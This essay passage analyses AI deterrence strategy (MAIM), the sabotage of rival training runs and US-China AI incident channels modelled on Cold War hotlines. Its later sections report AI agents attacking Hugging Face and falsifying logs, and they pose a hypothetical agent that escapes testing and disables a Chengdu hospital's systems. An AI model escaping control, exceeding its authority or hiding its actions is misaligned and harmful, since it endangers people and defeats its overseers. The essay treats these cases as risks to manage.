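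Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the reasons. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

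A government that accepts the argument should therefore leave some of the weaknesses unfixed. MAIM's proponents would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that might alarm a rival. A Cold War precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

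MAIM otherwise works quite differently from MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr says it inverts MAD's logic, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation, and conclude that critics should not judge it by MAD's conditions. That is fair, but it also means that MAD's success is not much evidence for MAIM.

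A closer precedent is the American response to China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy's officials considered attacking it, and in 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action. Khrushchev was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. States have bombed the nuclear plants of weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but none has attacked a great power's programme. The United States held back in 1963 even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and China now has hundreds.

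### What would trigger a strike?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress involves no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a leading state could advance in steps too small to justify a rival's attack on any particular day.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that a rival strikes if

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the project will bring its owner dominance, L is the loss to the rival if it does, and C is the cost of the retaliation the rival expects. Let L be 100. The table shows what the rival does at two values of C.

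| Rival's estimate of p | p × L | If C = 20 | If C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 0.3 | 30 | Strikes | Holds back |
| 0.5 | 50 | Strikes | Strikes |

If C is 20 and the true value of p is 0.1, the rival should hold back. If its analysts mistakenly put p at 0.3, it attacks. Nobody can measure p, and two competent analysts could easily disagree by that much. The project's owner could prevent this mistaken attack by threatening enough retaliation to raise C to 40. But then the rival would also hold back when p really was 0.3, so the threat of sabotage would no longer deter such projects.

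The chance of at least one mistake also grows over time. Suppose p stays at 0.1, and each month the analysts have a 2 per cent chance of estimating it above 0.2, the point at which the rival strikes. If the monthly assessments are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years is about 70 per cent. A real government would probably check again before attacking, which would reduce the risk, but it might have little time to do so. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

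Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with complete autonomy. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If a state misjudges the line, a rival can warn it with a mild act of sabotage before anyone takes more serious action.

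Vague threats can deter, but vagueness is more dangerous with AI than with power grids. AI companies automate a little more of their research every year in the ordinary course of business, whereas ordinary operation does not bring a power grid closer to destruction. Recursion would also be as hard to identify under MAIM as under Khanna's proposed ban, and it might come too late to serve as a warning. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they could observe each other better.

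### Can a rival see what is happening?

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. This is a good objection if neither side can see what the other is doing. A leader that expects sabotage will hold back, but a rival that expects the leader to hold back has no reason to sabotage it. A leader that expects no sabotage will race, which gives the rival a reason to sabotage it. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random, so that the leader races some of the time and the rival sabotages some of the time.

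If the rival can see the leader's choice before making its own, the problem disappears. The leader knows that racing will bring a strike, so it holds back and the rival leaves it alone. MAIM's stability therefore depends largely on whether the rival can see what the leader is doing.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they might miss a better algorithm, which could matter more. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. Arnold says the United States might sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant for a national cloud service, mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a new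 design and do nothing. Both governments would also have reason to spread false information about their progress. Better spying would help, but a spy who can judge how advanced a model is can probably steal it too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that poor visibility would tempt states to strike even if MAIM had never been proposed. They want to improve visibility through the kinds of data-centre inspection that treaty drafters propose. This is a reasonable answer if governments already see a rival's training run as a threat to their survival, as MAIM assumes. If they don't, the doctrine could lead them to see it that way and so create the danger it is supposed to manage.

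It is not clear that Beijing currently thinks this way. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, which fits the emphasis Chan described on spreading AI through the economy. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, his greatest concern was social stability, followed by cyber threats. But he also said that no country should monopolise AI power.

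In the volume edited for RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let anyone disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never test such a complicated operation and the defender could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. If he is right, a state has much less to fear from a rival's AGI. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that leaders may still attack if they believe, even wrongly, that their deterrent is about to fail.

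### Can sabotage stop a project?

Sabotage is most likely to work while a model is still in training, because the chips are concentrated in a few places and there may be little else to attack. Once training is finished, the weights can be copied to a dozen places the same day. The owner would then still have the model if an attacker destroyed the original data centre, but could run fewer copies of it, so the attack may still be worth doing.

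Even during training, sabotage may only cause a delay. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner can rebuild data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument does not depend on such strikes being possible. A state might instead ruin a training run by corrupting it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney adds that China might only have to say it had corrupted one. The Americans might then hesitate to trust their own model for military purposes.

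Theft could have a similar effect without physical destruction. A defender of MAIM commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

Under MAD, a state that attacked could lose most of its cities. Sabotage imposes a much smaller penalty, so its power to deter depends heavily on how likely it is to work. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and a failed attempt wastes 10. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is better than 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. To deter the attempt, rivals would have to be able to stop more than nine projects in ten.

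Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined state, because the threat would push that state towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. This is plausible, but that protection would also make the state harder to stop later. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone strikes could then block any attack.

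### Would a preventive attack start the war it was meant to avoid?

The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This arrangement resembles MAD more closely than MAIM does, and it would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

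Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage deters a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. That is true when a state is deciding whether to start a project, but after an attack the victim will want to know who was responsible. If Russia secretly wrecked an American training run, Washington might blame China. Training runs also fail from ordinary faults, and a nervous government could mistake such a failure for the first step of an attack.

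Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence rather than aggression. In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, which makes the comparison less reassuring. One case does not show that sabotage leads to war, and the two countries had many other reasons to fight. But a similar escalation with China would be far more dangerous, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

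Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole argument holds. The figures are personal judgements, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight. Delaney is a sympathetic reviewer, but his estimate is too low to support the claim that MAIM is the default.

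The main alternative is to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, monitor each other's progress closely, and invest in resilience. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends making the AI industry more resilient and building defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

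These proposals conflict with MAIM, which requires states to leave their data centres vulnerable. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, resilience is clearly better, because rivals would gain little by attacking and protection would reduce the temptation further. If recursion could put one country far ahead within months, a rival might see the same protection as preparation for a breakout. Governments have to choose how to build data centres now, before they know which view is right. The backups and early warning that RAND's players wanted would be useful in both cases and much less provocative than a buried supercomputer.

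### When the owner is not in control

All these calculations assume that a government can control what its AI does. Nuclear strategists could mostly assume the same about warheads, because a warhead does not act by itself. Anyone who wanted to prevent its use could threaten the people who controlled it. Such threats cannot deter an AI system that has escaped, because its owner may be willing to stop it but unable to.

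Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion one of the most likely ways to lose control of an AI system, so deterring recursion would also prevent some escapes. The threat might be more credible here than against a bid for dominance, since even the owner's allies would have reason to want the project stopped. But it has to succeed before the system escapes. After that, putting more pressure on the owner achieves nothing, and may do harm if the owner hides the escape for fear of retaliation.

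If a model escaped from an American company and attacked China's military networks, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings raised this problem in a proposal reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, she warned, and the country under attack could struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The system's owner might not know what had happened either. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

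The danger that AI escapes human control also gives rival states a reason for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the competition between superpowers and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and is more likely to do so the worse the state thinks losing control would be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that restraint by both countries is the rational choice for each. Such restraint depends largely on whether their leaders take the danger seriously. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", but Mint's *AI race* reports that a Chinese government framework published in September warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether AI could exceed human control.

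If an AI model had already escaped, the United States and China would face a problem they never had with nuclear weapons. Even if the United States allowed China to bomb a data centre running the model, the strike might destroy only one of many copies. If the United States offered to surrender the model, it would first have to find it.

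## Hotlines, incident notices and other confidence-building measures

Before offering to give anything up, an American president would have to reach someone in Beijing who believed him. Cold War governments set up channels for such conversations without giving up any weapons, and the United States and China have begun to set up similar channels for AI. Confidence-building measures like these demand less than any other form of nuclear control because a government only has to share information with its rival or listen to it.

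### What the Cold War agreements did

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other mostly through their embassies. One long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington, and a tougher one followed before the Americans had answered the first. The Soviet ambassador sent his telegrams to the Western Union office by bicycle messenger. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio to save time.

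The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone many people imagine, because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate. Operators tested it every hour, and the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and other harmless texts.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers launched aircraft to help it. Soviet warships were shadowing the carriers, and their crews might have thought the Americans were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going. This is probably the best precedent for a notice about an AI incident, because Johnson gave an innocent explanation for something alarming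 that the Soviets could see for themselves.

Accidents with nuclear weapons were part of the background to the next agreement. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In September 1971 the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if they could create a risk of war, and to give notice before test-firing missiles beyond their own territory towards the other.

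At sea, American and Soviet crews endangered each other through deliberate harassment. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American carrier. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required crews to keep a safe distance, signal what they were about to do, and stop aiming guns and missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

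In 1987, when relations had begun to recover, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The centres are staffed around the clock and mostly carry routine messages, such as notices of missile tests. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used them to reassure the Kremlin that US forces had not gone on alert against Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, War on the Rocks (2026) reports.

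### How much they achieved

None of these agreements limited weapons, so the case for them depends on whether they prevented accidents or misunderstandings. That case is strongest for the Incidents at Sea agreement, because navies keep records of near misses. US officers reported fewer dangerous encounters after 1972, and the yearly meetings continued even when relations were at their worst in the early 1980s. Relations were already improving in 1972, which probably accounts for part of the change. The agreement also did not prevent deliberate acts. In 1988 two Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their presence.

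Historians can show that leaders sent messages over the hotline, but not that a war would have followed without them. The United States used the line again during the Middle East war of 1973, but still put its forces on worldwide alert. In 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' emails, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the warning prevented further interference.

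A channel also doesn't help with questions that a government is afraid to ask. As far as anyone knows, Soviet leaders did not use the hotline during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 to ask whether it was cover for an attack. If they suspected that it was, a denial would hardly have reassured them.

Governments can also abandon these measures easily. From 1975 European states developed a system for exchanging information about their armed forces, now set out in the Vienna Document. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop taking part. War on the Rocks adds that such a withdrawal can be a useful warning. The record suggests that confidence-building measures require little of governments and sometimes work, mostly when both sides want to avoid the same accident.

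### From Geneva to Washington

China has almost no nuclear risk-reduction agreements with the United States, so the two countries' talks on AI had little to build on. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. According to Sullivan, the meeting produced no significant results but identified risks that needed more work. The two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as treating the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while the Americans sent specialists in AI safety and national security.

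In September 2024, China declined to join a non-binding declaration in Seoul that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle in the joint statement with Biden. Sullivan thinks this was harder for Beijing than it looks, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies and a statement with the United States would show that China and Russia differed.

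Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. But Perry World House observes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow letting a machine launch missiles on its own. The statement also does not cover AI that supplies the information people use to decide. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. Even if that is an exaggeration, a human who ordered an attack after reading such a report would have complied with the statement.

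The two governments then held no official talks on AI for two years, a gap that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said the two sides also wanted protocols so they could agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

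Trump and Xi announced the dialogue and the channel after their Washington summit later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which differ slightly. Their descriptions of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November differ more.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
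| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should remain under human control |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. They should still agree on a term. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, and a lawyer could argue that an accident need not be reported because the model involved was not superintelligent.

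Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the summit's eight results. It also mentions a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum might eventually matter as much as the AI channel, because an AI incident between the two countries could quickly involve their militaries. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no date for opening the AI channel, and that neither side defined an incident or specified what information it would share.

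### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

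Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then said that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version is narrower and would let an AI system choose targets inside an operation that a general had approved. The interview is in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

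In Xinhua's even vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which does not commit either military to anything specific. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

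Trump had resisted guardrails in September, but back in Washington he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had met or that the incident channel had opened. The practical arrangements remained about where they had been in September, although the presidents had given the subject more prominence.

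Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three leaders. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The declaration that followed commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, does not list AI among the declaration's points, and notes that all three governments published similar texts. A three-way agreement on AI in nuclear command remains unconfirmed. The negotiators may have discussed one and failed to agree, or the original report may have been wrong.

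### A notice from Washington

Suppose that the channel is working, and that an American company is testing an AI agent in Oregon. The agent gets out of its test environment, passes through rented servers in Singapore and breaks into networks in China. It shuts down the admissions system of a hospital in Chengdu, which starts turning ambulances away. The American government might send something like this:

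> At 06:10 GMT today an AI agent left a US company's test environment. It has entered computer networks in China, including at least one hospital's. No US agency ordered this. The company cut off the agent's computing power at 11:40 but cannot rule out copies elsewhere. We attach the network addresses it used. Please block them, keep your records of the intrusion and tell us what you find. We will write again within six hours.

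Almost everything in the message comes from the company, so Washington cannot send it until the company has noticed the escape, recognised the agent as its own, realised that the damage is in China and told the right official. In the real cases of 2026, OpenAI took about a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the American company needed even one day, the hospital would discover the attack first, and Beijing would start its own investigation without knowing that anyone in Oregon could explain it.

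The times in the notice could be wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the hospital's records show an intrusion at 04:30, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect the Americans of lying about when it began, even though the company had copied the time in the notice from its own logs in good faith.

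"No US agency ordered this" is the most important sentence and the hardest to verify. The president can ask his agencies, but only a handful of people might know about a covert operation. The company can vouch for its own staff, but not for an intruder who may have taken over the agent. Chinese officials would also remember that governments lie in private messages. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who was a back channel to the Kennedys, assured them that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons.

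Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows what would make the notice more convincing. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Let a be the chance that the United States would send a particular notice after an accident, and b the chance that it would send the same notice to cover up an attack. Then

chance of an accident, given the notice = a ÷ (a + b).

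With invented values for a and b:

| Notice | a | b | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance that nobody ordered it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| The same assurance after China has complained | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Early assurance, with the means to find and block the agent | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |

An assurance given after a complaint is almost worthless, because an attacker would also deny responsibility. The network addresses make the notice believable, since an attacker would rarely help the victim stop the attack. They are also the part Americans would be most reluctant to send, so a is only 0.5 in the last row. The company would worry about its trade secrets, and intelligence officials might object to showing China how the agent got in, because the same method might work on American networks.

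Even an excellent notice has to reach the people dealing with the damage. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. In the Chengdu case, a diplomat might have the notice while China's military hackers were preparing to retaliate.

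The opposite case might be harder, because leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. If someone in a third country ran a Chinese model that then damaged American networks, the developer would have no logs, so Beijing would have no facts to send. Washington might also suspect the worst, since Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks.

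### A shared interest with few shared facts

The best argument for the channel is that neither government gains from an AI agent that nobody controls. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted to cooperate with China for this reason. Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese expert cited by the newsletter AI Safety in China both worry about accidents that look like attacks. A channel needs no inspectors and reveals far less than treaty verification would. It might also be about as much as the two governments can manage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

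The shared interest is clear only when both sides know they are dealing with an accident. Speaking to VOA, Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. That distinction is sensible for an investigation, but officials cannot use it to decide when to call, because they often will not know which kind of incident they are facing. A rule for when to call would be safer if it were based on what officials can observe, such as damage to a hospital or intrusion into a military network.

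The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other of a possible nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on a warning system or a planned missile launch, all events that an officer could usually recognise. For AI, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but could produce a flood of notices, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify. Under Chan's, notice would come only after serious harm had begun, such as when a hospital was already turning patients away.

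Two thresholds for incident notices might be better than one. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about minor intrusions, much as the risk reduction centres do for missile tests, and pass anything serious to senior officials at once. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The routine notices would also keep staff in practice and give each side a record of whether the other's notices were accurate.

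These measures would not help if companies kept incidents to themselves. Triolo says both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The deadline would need to be short. A 2025 California law, for example, gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. Bessent wants AI companies to bear responsibility for what their agents do, which is fair, but it also gives them a reason to consult lawyers before reporting an incident. A law could reduce that incentive by treating prompt reporting as a partial defence.

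The private sector can be an obstacle, but Perry World House points out that companies' testing practices are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. American and Chinese staff could use published tests to describe what an escaped model was able to do.

China might not answer a hotline call in a crisis. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes withheld military contact to show displeasure, whereas Washington tends to think it is most needed when relations are worst. A Chinese duty officer may also be unable to say anything until the leadership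 has decided what happened.

There are some reasons to expect better of an AI channel. China voluntarily notified the United States of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it has rejected calls for a formal agreement to do so. In Shenzhen, Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China could set up its own nuclear risk reduction centre. A duty officer there could then at least receive an American notice at any hour, acknowledge it and alert the people who needed to know.

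The two governments could test the channel before they need it. The Chinese expert in *AI Safety in China* proposes joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. In a parallel exercise, each government could work through the Chengdu case at home, send the other a practice notice and time the reply. They would have to label the notices clearly to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979.
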